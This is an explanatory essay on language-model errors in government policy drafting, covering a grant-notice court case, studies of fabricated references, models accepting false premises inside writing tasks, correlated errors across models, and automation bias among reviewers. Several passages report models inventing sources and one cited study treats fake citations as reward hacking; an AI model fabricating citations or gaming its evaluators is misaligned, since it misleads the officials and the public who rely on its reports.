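On 2 September, the plaintiffs then asked the court to hold the programme's funds (Georgetown Law, 2026). They probably filed at that time because the budget year ended on 30 September, when agencies generally lose money they have not yet committed. HHS responded on 11 September and the plaintiffs replied five days later. Georgetown Law's list of filings runs to 16 September and includes no ruling on the motion.

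### Does the test reach errors of reasoning?

The test applies to errors of reasoning at least as directly as to false sources, because courts look for a rational connection between the facts an agency found and the choice it made.

In one example from the ruling, HHS required grantees to let parents withdraw their children from any content that might burden their religious exercise, and cited *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision. The decision exists, but it concerns schools, and HHS did not explain why it should apply to the many grant-funded programmes that take place elsewhere.

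That gap is easy for a judge to see. A technical error is harder to challenge because the judge needs expert witnesses to explain it, the agency can bring its own experts, and judges are reluctant to overrule an agency on its own subject. If an agency had set tariffs with the April 2025 formula, challengers could have pointed out that the formula's pass-through figure contradicted the study it cited. This looks like an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, so they would have had a strong case on that point. A dispute over the right elasticity would have been much harder to win, since the research supports a range of values.

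No court applied the test to the formula. The challengers disputed the president's power to impose tariffs, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act.

### What courts can't review

The plaintiffs in *Hennepin County* had standing, a personal stake in the dispute, because they had lost grants and could not compete for new ones without changing their programmes. Most policy documents create no such stake, and a researcher who merely notices an invented source in a government report does not have one.

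The challenged action must also be a final decision with legal consequences. The funding notices qualified because HHS had written that it would not fund applications that did not align with its priorities. The MAHA report awards no money and binds nobody, so a court would probably have had nothing to set aside, even though the report contained more invented sources than the notices.

The judge also needs a legal standard for reviewing the agency's decision. In this case, Congress had required Tier 1 programmes to be "proven effective". If Congress had instead given the agency a lump sum without restrictions, the same seven citations might never have come before a judge, because courts generally won't review how an agency spends such money.

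Even a binding policy can be hard to challenge early. In a separate family-planning suit, the government argued in *Defendants Combined Reply re Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the claims were premature because every harm "awaits a future application". It cited *Hennepin County* as an example of what the family-planning suit lacked.

Court review is also too slow to prevent some of the harm. Cooper ruled eight weeks after HHS published the notices, which is quick for a court, but Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had already begun laying off staff. King County expected to run out of money for its three-year study within two months. A win may not last, since an agency that loses for lack of good reasons can reissue the policy with better ones. HHS brought back many of the same conditions less than nine months after Howell's ruling. It could also remove the five bad citations and try again,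 although it would still need evidence for body literacy.

### False citations in government lawyers' own filings

Government lawyers have also put false citations before judges. In Minnesota, the attorney general's office filed an expert's declaration in a lawsuit about deepfakes (realistic fake videos). Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge scolds state over AI errors in ‘deepfakes’ lawsuit* (2025) reports that the expert cited two non-existent articles and admitted that the errors came from his use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

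In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2026), the court examined a quotation that a government lawyer, Renfer, had attributed to an appeals court. The appeals court's opinion contains similar words but uses them to introduce an exception. The *Fivehouse* court concluded that "at best, Renfer misquoted it".

Judge Brasel criticised Justice Department lawyers in a case about immigration detainees' access to their attorneys. According to Boing Boing, she wrote that two quotations in their brief do not appear in the case they cited or in any relevant decision she could find from that appeals court. Raw Story's *Legal experts taken aback as judge catches ICE lawyers citing non-existent cases* reports that immigration advocates suspected AI, but neither outlet offers proof. Contrary to the headline, the cited case, *Planned Parenthood v. Rounds*, is real, but the lawyers attributed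 to it words and a legal rule that it does not contain.

In court, people find errors like these fairly quickly because the opposing side is paid to look for them and a judge can look up a cited case in minutes. The seven citations in the HHS notices received the same scrutiny only because the department had cancelled the grants of organisations that had lawyers.

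## Why do language models produce plausible but wrong policy reasoning?

Experiments suggest four reasons why a model's draft can sound right and be wrong. Models guess when they lack an answer. They often build on a false assumption in the question instead of correcting it. They offer a crude method when somebody asks for an easy one. Different models also make many of the same mistakes, so an official who consults a second chatbot may get the same error.

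Most of these experiments use questions with a known answer, such as a date or a reference, because policy reasoning is much harder to mark. Applying their results to a tariff or a grant programme takes some judgement.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the clearest account of guessing by language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

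Before a company turns a model into a chatbot, it trains the model to predict an enormous body of text. The model can learn spelling from patterns across many examples, but it can learn a person's birthday only from a text that states it, because nothing else about the person predicts the date. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appeared only once in that text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The volume and page numbers of an obscure article are similarly arbitrary.

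The proof doesn't show that invention is inevitable. As they point out, a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never invent anything. Companies train their models further after the text-prediction stage, and could in principle teach them to say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai's team examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

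They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0, but a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) leaves p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 per cent sure then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it does better to abstain. Under ordinary scoring, the same model has an expected score of +0.6 points, and even a model that is 5 per cent sure gains by guessing.

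This argument identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how many errors it causes. It also applies less well to policy drafting, which is unlike a quiz with one right answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a related argument that fits drafting better. Developers also train models on judgements of which answers are better, and these favour answers that look well supported. An evaluator who doesn't look up the references will rate a fabricated citation as highly as a genuine one.

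An experiment in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the guessing account some support. The researchers asked several models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. The models were more likely to answer that they didn't know when the work was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to give a guess some chance of being right. Much policy evidence, such as a study of nurse staffing in one province, is probably obscure in this sense.

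A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether it admits ignorance. When Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models for use by Dutch public bodies in *From Values to Benchmarks*, a high score for correct answers did not imply a high score for admitting ignorance. The Amsterdam city staff who advised them had said they could accept a model that fails to answer, as long as it is honest about its limits. An agency that chose its model by accuracy alone could easily overlook whether it admits ignorance.

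### How often do models invent sources now?

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder whose figures people still quote. Walters and Wilder had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent.

The best evidence on newer models without web search comes from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published medical papers, asked 26 models to supply the missing reference, and searched four bibliographic indexes for every title the models gave. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3 per cent of the references and got 31.8 per cent right in every detail.

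The two studies set different tasks, so their results don't show that models have become worse since GPT-4. Walters and Wilder let the models choose what to cite, while Topaz and colleagues demanded a complete reference for one particular sentence. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had been fabricated, so the models had no original to reproduce.

Models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 per cent, largely because it declined to answer 52.1 per cent of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3 per cent of the time. Only one other model declined at all often. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8 per cent of its responses, but got every detail right in only 48.1 per cent. Across all the models, the most common error in references to real papers was in the list of authors, where the first author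 was typically correct and the co-authors were invented.

Web search makes models much less likely to invent references, but it does much less to stop them from citing sources that don't support their claims. In their main test, Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations with models about law, medicine, research and coding. Except in the coding conversations, they told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. Grading software then fetched the cited sources, in full where it could, and compared them with the claims. The table shows the results for research questions.

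| Model | Web search | Claims with a bad reference | Claims the cited source did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking mode) | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking mode) | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |

The two kinds of failure overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. With search on, about 23 per cent of Claude's claims and 46 per cent of GPT-5.2's had a sound reference that did not support them. A language model did the grading, and it agreed with human graders on 88 per cent of these judgements, compared with 92.5 per cent agreement between two human graders. Companies have released stronger models since this test, so the rates may be lower today.

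One reason for the unsupported claims is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they often had to work without the full paper. Government reports and economics papers are mostly PDFs, and a model that has only an abstract or a search snippet may fill in the rest. Search did not solve the problem in law either. GPT-5.2's overall error rate on legal questions was slightly higher with search (35.6 per cent) than without it (33.5 per cent). *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools fabricated material 17 to 33 per cent of the time, although they consult a database of cases before answering.

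Training models to search the web may lead them to invent more references when they cannot search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares open models from 2025 and 2026 on mathematics questions, without internet access. The newer models cited far more works, and the number of fake references per answer rose in all four pairs of old and new models. The paper conjectures that developers now reward models for citing what they find online, and that the models keep citing even without web access. If so, an agency that switches off web access for security reasons may get more invented references than it expects.

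### Answers inside a false premise

A model may have the right information and still not correct the person asking. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 requests that each contained a false claim. One asked for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize speech on relativity, although he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. Each model received each request on its own, and then as part of an ordinary writing task with a background, a format and an instruction such as "no disclaimers needed". The table shows how often six of the models corrected the false claim.

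| Model | Request on its own | Request within a writing task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The right-hand column overstates how often the models would fail in a single use. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of each writing task and counted a failure if the model fully accepted the false claim in any of them. Their breakdown by type of instruction is a better guide to a single request. When given the full writing task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4 per cent of the false claims, GPT-5.1 accepted 30 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 60 per cent. When given the bare request, none accepted more than about 3 per cent.

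Chen and colleagues distinguish this from sycophancy, a model's tendency to put the user's approval ahead of accuracy, which other researchers have linked to training on human ratings. In their test, the pressure came from the task. Adding only the user's background, such as "I'm an analyst covering this industry", raised acceptance by 0.4 percentage points on average. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, and a hint that the user wanted no extra commentary by 10.1. In real policy work the two pressures could easily combine, since officials who request a draft often have a view about what it should conclude.

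The researchers also examined the internal calculations of one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. False claims tend to contain words to which a model assigns low probability, and this model assigned about equally low probabilities to the false claims whether or not it corrected them. When the researchers added a signal associated with correction to its internal calculations, the model corrected 58 per cent of the false claims it had previously left uncorrected. This suggests that, at least in this case, the model's calculations already contained information about the error. Whether the same is true of the much larger commercial models is unknown.

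The false claims in this test were mostly plain errors of fact. "Trade deficits are caused by unfair barriers" is instead a disputed claim about causes, and some people in government believe it. A model might be less likely to correct it, or might reasonably treat it as the user's position. The test provides only limited evidence about such claims. Qwen3.5-9B fully accepted 44 per cent of the false claims about causes, close to its average for all claims.

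Telling a model to challenge bad premises can make it dispute sound ones too. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this on small open models. With an ordinary prompt, one model explicitly disputed none of the false premises. When instructed to challenge them, it disputed 74 per cent of them but also 57 per cent of the sound ones. It denied, for example, that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. A second model disputed sound premises slightly more often than false ones. The larger models in Chen and colleagues' test would probably do better, since they caught nearly all the plain errors when there were no other complications. But an official who gets many baseless objections will soon stop reading them.

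### Easy methods and deletable warnings

In April 2025, chatbot users who asked for an "easy" way to set tariffs mostly got a simple ratio. The word "easy" may have led to the simple answer, but this explanation is partly conjecture because nobody appears to have published an experiment on how often the word has this effect.

In a model's training text, a short calculation usually follows a request for an easy one, so the model is likely to supply a short one too. For many everyday quantities, such as pass rates and market shares, the short calculation divides a part by a whole. Dividing a trade deficit by imports has the same form. The result is a percentage, like a tariff, and it lies between 0 and 100 for any country with a deficit. It therefore looks plausible as a tariff rate, although it measures something different.

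The same problem can arise in any field. In an invented example, a health ministry asks a chatbot for an easy way to rank hospitals, and the chatbot suggests dividing deaths by admissions. Hospital A lost 60 of its 2,000 patients, or 3 per cent, and Hospital B lost 20 of 1,000, or 2 per cent, so B ranks higher. But half of A's patients arrived seriously ill, compared with a tenth of B's. Among the seriously ill, A lost 5 per cent and B lost 8 per cent. Among the others, A lost 1 per cent and B lost about 1.3 per cent. A had a lower death rate in both groups but ranks below B because more of its patients were seriously ill.

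A current chatbot would probably add a warning that some hospitals treat sicker patients, which makes the answer as a whole defensible. But the warning is in a separate paragraph and the formula works without it, so the official can paste the formula into a spreadsheet and leave out the warning. Anyone who later sees the ranking can't tell that there was a warning. That failure is due at least as much to the official as to the model.

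The user can also stop the warning from appearing by making requests that are ordinary when preparing a minister's briefing. Chen and colleagues varied how strongly a request discouraged corrections, always with a limit of 50 words. With no such instruction, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 10 per cent of the false claims. It accepted 61 per cent when the user said there was no need to verify the basics, and 90 per cent when the user asked for plain statements of fact without caveats. The corresponding rates for Gemini 3 Flash were 17, 84 and 97 per cent.

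GPT-5.1 accepted fewer false claims (38 per cent) when the request also told it to ignore its safety guidelines, perhaps because such wording triggers its training to refuse. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 14.7 per cent of false claims with no word limit, 29.3 per cent with a 50-word limit and 39.5 per cent with a 3,000-word limit, so lack of space does not fully explain the missing corrections.

### When several models agree

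Different language models make the same mistakes much more often than human experts who work separately. It is sensible to trust an answer that such experts all give, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. A careful official might also trust an answer that several chatbots all give, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies, so shared errors may become more common as models improve.

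Comparing models' shared errors with random choice can exaggerate how unusual they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how closely the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini moved together when they forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Earlier research puts the usual figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3, though the comparison is rough.

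Language models often make the same mistakes, so taking a vote among them doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the others often outvoted it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems and found 172 that all four got wrong.

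Suppose that each of four chatbots gets 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all four are right 41 per cent of the time and all four are wrong 0.16 per cent of the time, so an answer they all give is wrong about once in 250 cases.

Now suppose that half of each chatbot's errors come from questions that all four get wrong, and the rest are independent. Those shared questions make up 10 per cent of the total, and all four chatbots are right 56 per cent of the time. When all four give the same answer, it is wrong in about 15 per cent of cases, hardly better than the 20 per cent for one chatbot alone.

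Companies train their language models on much of the same text, so when models make the same error on a policy question, it is likely to be a popular misconception. An official who shares the misconception will find the answer more convincing. The chatbots that gave much the same tariff method in April 2025 were also answering similar leading prompts, which is another reason not to treat their agreement as support for the method.

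Agreement between models probably means more when the question is whether an obscure article exists. There are many ways to invent a reference, and when Topaz and colleagues' models fabricated one, it rarely resembled the fake that had appeared in print. If two models separately name the same article, it may well be real, though both could still be wrong about what it says.

### Tests of policy work

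*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few benchmarks that use government documents. It contains 1,000 extracts from official Chinese and English policy texts, and asks models to find and interpret a clause, propose a solution to a practical problem, and judge whether something complies with the policy. More than ten models were tested. Those that work through intermediate steps before answering did best overall, but judging compliance remained difficult. The paper calls an answer that looks reasonable but departs from what the policy intends a "false success".

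POLIS-Bench tests whether a model can read a policy, and it treats the policy as correct. A model could score full marks on a question about the April 2025 tariffs by finding Indonesia's rate of 32 per cent and explaining how it applies. The test wouldn't reward it for noticing that the rate makes no sense. The Amsterdam tests cover factual accuracy and honesty about ignorance, among other things, but they don't test economic reasoning either.

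Stronger models have improved most on questions with a definite answer. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the average error rate fell from 85 per cent for GPT-5-nano, a small model, to 54 per cent for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, and to 38 per cent with web search. But more reasoning did not help Claude Opus 4.5, which made errors in about 45 per cent of its claims about law at low, medium and high reasoning effort. There is much less evidence on whether newer models are better at noticing that a policy's conclusion doesn't follow.

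Researchers could test this by giving models real policy arguments, some sound and some with a planted flaw, such as a retail-price figure in a formula that needs an import-price one. They would count both the flaws the models found and the sound arguments the models wrongly rejected. They should also ask for a briefing or a press release as well as a critique, because the models' behaviour changed so much when Chen and colleagues turned a question into a writing task. The tariff formula itself would be a poor choice, because economists' criticisms of it are probably in newer models' training data.

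## Why do reviewers let such drafts through?

An official may accept a language model's output without checking it, and the people who clear the document may then accept the official's draft. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, helps explain the official's behavior, and many experiments have measured it. The later reviewers' behavior looks more like ordinary trust between colleagues. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chain of officials catches a model's errors in a policy document, so that part of the explanation relies on the known cases and some arithmetic.

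### What reviewers look at

Officials who clear a document usually check that it is clearly worded, fits government policy and won't cause trouble for their own department. They can do all of this without opening a source. A long reference list reassures them, because compiling one used to take weeks of reading. Before chatbots, citing a non-existent article also nearly always required lying, and most reviewers don't suspect their colleagues of that.

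Fluent text may make reviewers even less careful. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that a model's advice seems more credible than older kinds of automated advice because it comes with a well-written explanation. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that none of the studies it found had tested the idea directly.

Reviewers often don't know that a model was involved. Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise*, a survey of the British public sector, found that more than half of respondents used generative AI and 41.9 per cent had come across errors it had caused in their work. Many officials therefore know that models make mistakes, but this doesn't help a reviewer who thinks a colleague wrote the draft from their own reading, as reviewers of South Africa's AI policy presumably did.

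A specialist could notice a wrong claim without knowing where it came from, but only if somebody asks them to review the draft in time. Trump settled on his tariff formula less than three hours before he announced it, so an economist who objected at that point would have been asking him to cancel the announcement.

Reviewers also rely on someone before them to have checked the draft. A manager assumes that the drafter read the sources, the lawyers assume that the manager asked about them, and the head of the department sees two signatures and adds a third. Each of them is acting sensibly if someone earlier did check. South Africa's draft AI policy got through Cabinet with its fictitious references still in it.

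Courts have had the same problem. According to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotes, misstated case outcomes and allegations nobody had made. The institute attributes these lapses to automation bias, but a judge who signs what trusted staff have drafted would make the same mistake even without using a chatbot.

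### Experiments with public officials

The experiment closest to real government drafting is encouraging. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. The officials wrote follow-up questions to claimants and employers in real past cases, sometimes starting from a model's draft and sometimes alone. They sent the model's draft unedited only 22 per cent of the time. The agency's quality reviewers, who didn't know who had written what, clearly preferred the edited versions to the unedited drafts.

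Magesh and colleagues found little evidence of automation bias. But they did not plant errors in the drafts, so the trial doesn't show how many the officials would have caught. The eight officials had volunteered or been chosen rather than drawn at random, and they had no backlog of claims. Even without the model, they wrote better questions than the agency had originally sent in the same cases. Reviewers preferred the trial version 56 per cent of the time and the original 26 per cent, so the extra time and attention may have mattered more than the software.

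Two experiments with simpler decision aids also suggest that some public servants resist bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong advice on an easy item, the odds of following it were about 60 per cent lower for West Point participants than for the public. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, participants overrode an algorithm when the evidence contradicted it, but were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. The stereotype effect did not recur in a further test with Dutch civil servants. If reviewers treat policy drafts similarly, they will be least critical of drafts that match what they already believe.

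The best test with planted errors used people who work alongside officials. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps, a federal benefit for buying food. A control group saw only the questions. The others also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question, and the researchers varied how many suggestions were wrong.

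Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which at least 75 per cent of the control group answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut that share by about two thirds. The caseworkers were also poor judges of their chatbot's accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.04 between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it was. They spent about as long on each question with a suggestion as without one (37 and 38 seconds), which suggests that they did not use the chatbot's help to free up time for checking.

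### Experiments with other professionals

Doctors have taken part in more of these experiments than any other profession. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors were given unaltered recommendations, while the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

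The doctors who received errors scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. This is the average across all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If their scores on those three were unaffected, they scored about 28 points lower on the three with flawed advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a starker result from 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggested ratings. They thought the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. More experienced radiologists did somewhat better on the misleading cases, though even very experienced ones got fewer than half of them right.

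Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, tested 359 people recruited by a university laboratory on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Those with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those without (77 against 65 per cent), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

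| Participants | Task | Correct in the comparison condition | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 caseworkers | Food-stamp rules | 38% (no advice) | About 20% |
| 44 doctors | Diagnosis | 84.9% (sound advice) | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammograms | 79.7% (correct advice) | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammograms | 82.3% (correct advice) | 45.5% |
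| 359 laboratory participants | Puzzles | 45.8% (no chatbot) | 31.5% |

The rows can't be compared with each other, because some experiments tested wrong advice against no advice and others against good advice. The caseworkers' figures cover only the 35 questions that ever came with a wrong suggestion, and those questions were harder than average.

Not every study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that did and four that didn't. All four that didn't had experts doing their own kind of work. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers, who had little reason to care about the answers. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's report on the patient and those of doctors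 who didn't.

However, the radiologists were experts doing their own job, and the wrong ratings still misled them badly. Expertise seems to offer some protection, but not enough. This matters for government because the officials who draft and clear policy are often generalists.

### Did warnings, explanations or training help?

All 44 doctors in the Pakistan trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically, but the errors still misled them. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial couldn't measure this because it had no untrained group.

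*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which AI explanations made people rely on AI too much, and other research in which explanations reduced over-reliance because they made checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify. A reviewer who decides to check can easily identify a fabricated citation but not a wrong elasticity, and a fluent paragraph defending the wrong figure could make the reviewer more likely to accept it.

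Gosciak and colleagues found limited evidence in earlier research that warnings work, and caution that they may also put people off correct advice. Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's has worked better, according to *Trusting the Tool*. A reviewer can't easily do this with a finished draft, because it already contains the answer.

Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants became far more likely to override wrong advice when the researchers paid them for accuracy and told them at once whether each answer was right. Payment helped less in the experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, which doesn't mention such feedback. Participants answered questions about visual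 details in films with advice from a model that was usually wrong. The advice cut their accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent, and payment raised it only to 16 per cent.

The difference may come from the feedback, although the tasks differed too. Officials who clear documents get hardly any feedback. Someone who passes a false reference usually hears about it months later from a journalist, or never. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. When many people share responsibility for signing off a document, none of them is likely to get immediate, personal feedback.

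### The arithmetic of serial review

Several weak reviewers can add up to a strong review if they work independently. Suppose that four officials read a draft in turn, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of catching a particular error. The chance that all four miss it is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

Together they catch the error about three times in four. Now suppose that each official reads less carefully because three others are also reading, and that this cuts each one's chance to 5 per cent. The chance that all four miss the error becomes:

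0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

Together, the four reviewers now catch the error 19 per cent of the time. A single official who knew that nobody else would check, and so kept the original 30 per cent chance of catching it, would do better than all four. Matching the four independent reviewers would take 28 of the relaxed ones. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how far reliance on colleagues lowers a reviewer's attention, but the calculation shows why a long list of signatures can offer less protection against errors than a short one.

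Reviewers can also miss the same errors because they lack the same knowledge, even if they don't rely on each other. Suppose any careful reader could notice half of the errors in a draft, but only an economist could notice the other half. Four generalists each catch 60 per cent of the ordinary errors and none of the economic ones, so each catches 30 per cent of the total. Together they miss under 3 per cent of the ordinary errors but all of the economic ones, or about 51 per cent of the total.

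A fifth generalist would barely change that figure. An economist who caught 60 per cent of the economic errors, and no others, would reduce it to 21 per cent. A department that responds to a scandal by adding another generalist reviewer will therefore probably achieve little.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93, because they missed partly different ones. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. He did not count false alarms. Human reviewers probably also find it harder to notice a missing study than a wrong sentence.

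### Is this just an old failure of review?

A sceptic could say that this problem isn't specific to language models, because reviewers have always passed bad work, and a department that checked its sources would catch a chatbot's fabrications along with people's mistakes.

The best-known example is *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90 per cent of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1 per cent a year since the Second World War. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper to argue for spending cuts.

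Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't. He obtained the original spreadsheet, and in 2013 he and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published what was wrong with it. A formula that should have averaged 20 countries left out the first five in the alphabet, from Australia to Denmark. The paper also excluded some years of data. It weighted countries equally however many years of high debt they had, so one terrible year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 ordinary years in Britain.

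Correcting all of this raised average growth in the high-debt group from −0.1 to 2.2 per cent. The spreadsheet slip accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the slip but defended their weighting, and pointed out that growth was still lower when debt was above 90 per cent of GDP than when it was below.

No chatbot was involved in this error, and the usual checks on a policy document would not have caught it. An official who looked up the paper would have found that it existed, that two eminent economists had written it and that the draft described it accurately. Finding the error took three years and access to the spreadsheet.

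People also often misreport their sources. Jergas and Baethge pooled studies of medical journals in 2015 and found that about a quarter of references did not accurately support the statement they accompanied, and roughly half of those errors were serious. The error rate was not much higher for the better of the two models with web search that Fan and colleagues tested on research questions, although the two studies graded support differently. By comparison, the 5 per cent of bad footnotes in ENISA's report is not alarming.

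Government decisions are often wrong too, so it would be unfair to compare a model's draft with the work of a perfect official. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44 per cent of food stamp refusals are incorrect and that the US Labor Department's workers' compensation system has an error rate of between 20 and 40 per cent.

The weakness in review is older than chatbots. But review worked as well as it did partly because drafts were slow to write and their authors usually understood them. Language models may make drafts faster to write and leave authors with a poorer understanding of them.

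### What models change

Language models make drafts faster to write but not faster to check. A chatbot can produce a list of references as long as the one in South Africa's draft AI policy, which has 67, in a minute or two. Looking up those 67 references at five minutes each takes over five and a half hours, and reading the works to see whether they support the text would take weeks.

Faster drafting can also reduce reviewers' time for each document. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports an experiment at Ireland's central bank in which staff with a model finished a document task 34 per cent faster than staff without one. An office that worked at that speed and spent the saved time on more documents would produce about 50 per cent more of them. Reviewers who used to spend four hours on each document would then have about two hours and 40 minutes. *When Helpfulness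 Overrides Causal Caution* cites research showing that people under a heavy mental load are especially likely to skip independent checks.

This is a projection, and models don't always save time. In the Colorado trial, the model saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which is indistinguishable from zero, because officials spent the time they gained on editing. The questionnaires they sent were slightly longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8.

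The loss of the drafter's own understanding worries me-too reviewers less than it should, because it is invisible on the page.

 

A reviewer who signs because others have signed never questions the drafter. A more careful reviewer might ask why the tariff formula uses 0.25. An economist who chose that number from a paper could explain the choice or discover the mistake while trying to, but a drafter who pasted it from a chatbot could only ask the chatbot. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which people with fluent help from a model felt they understood the subject well but learned the least.

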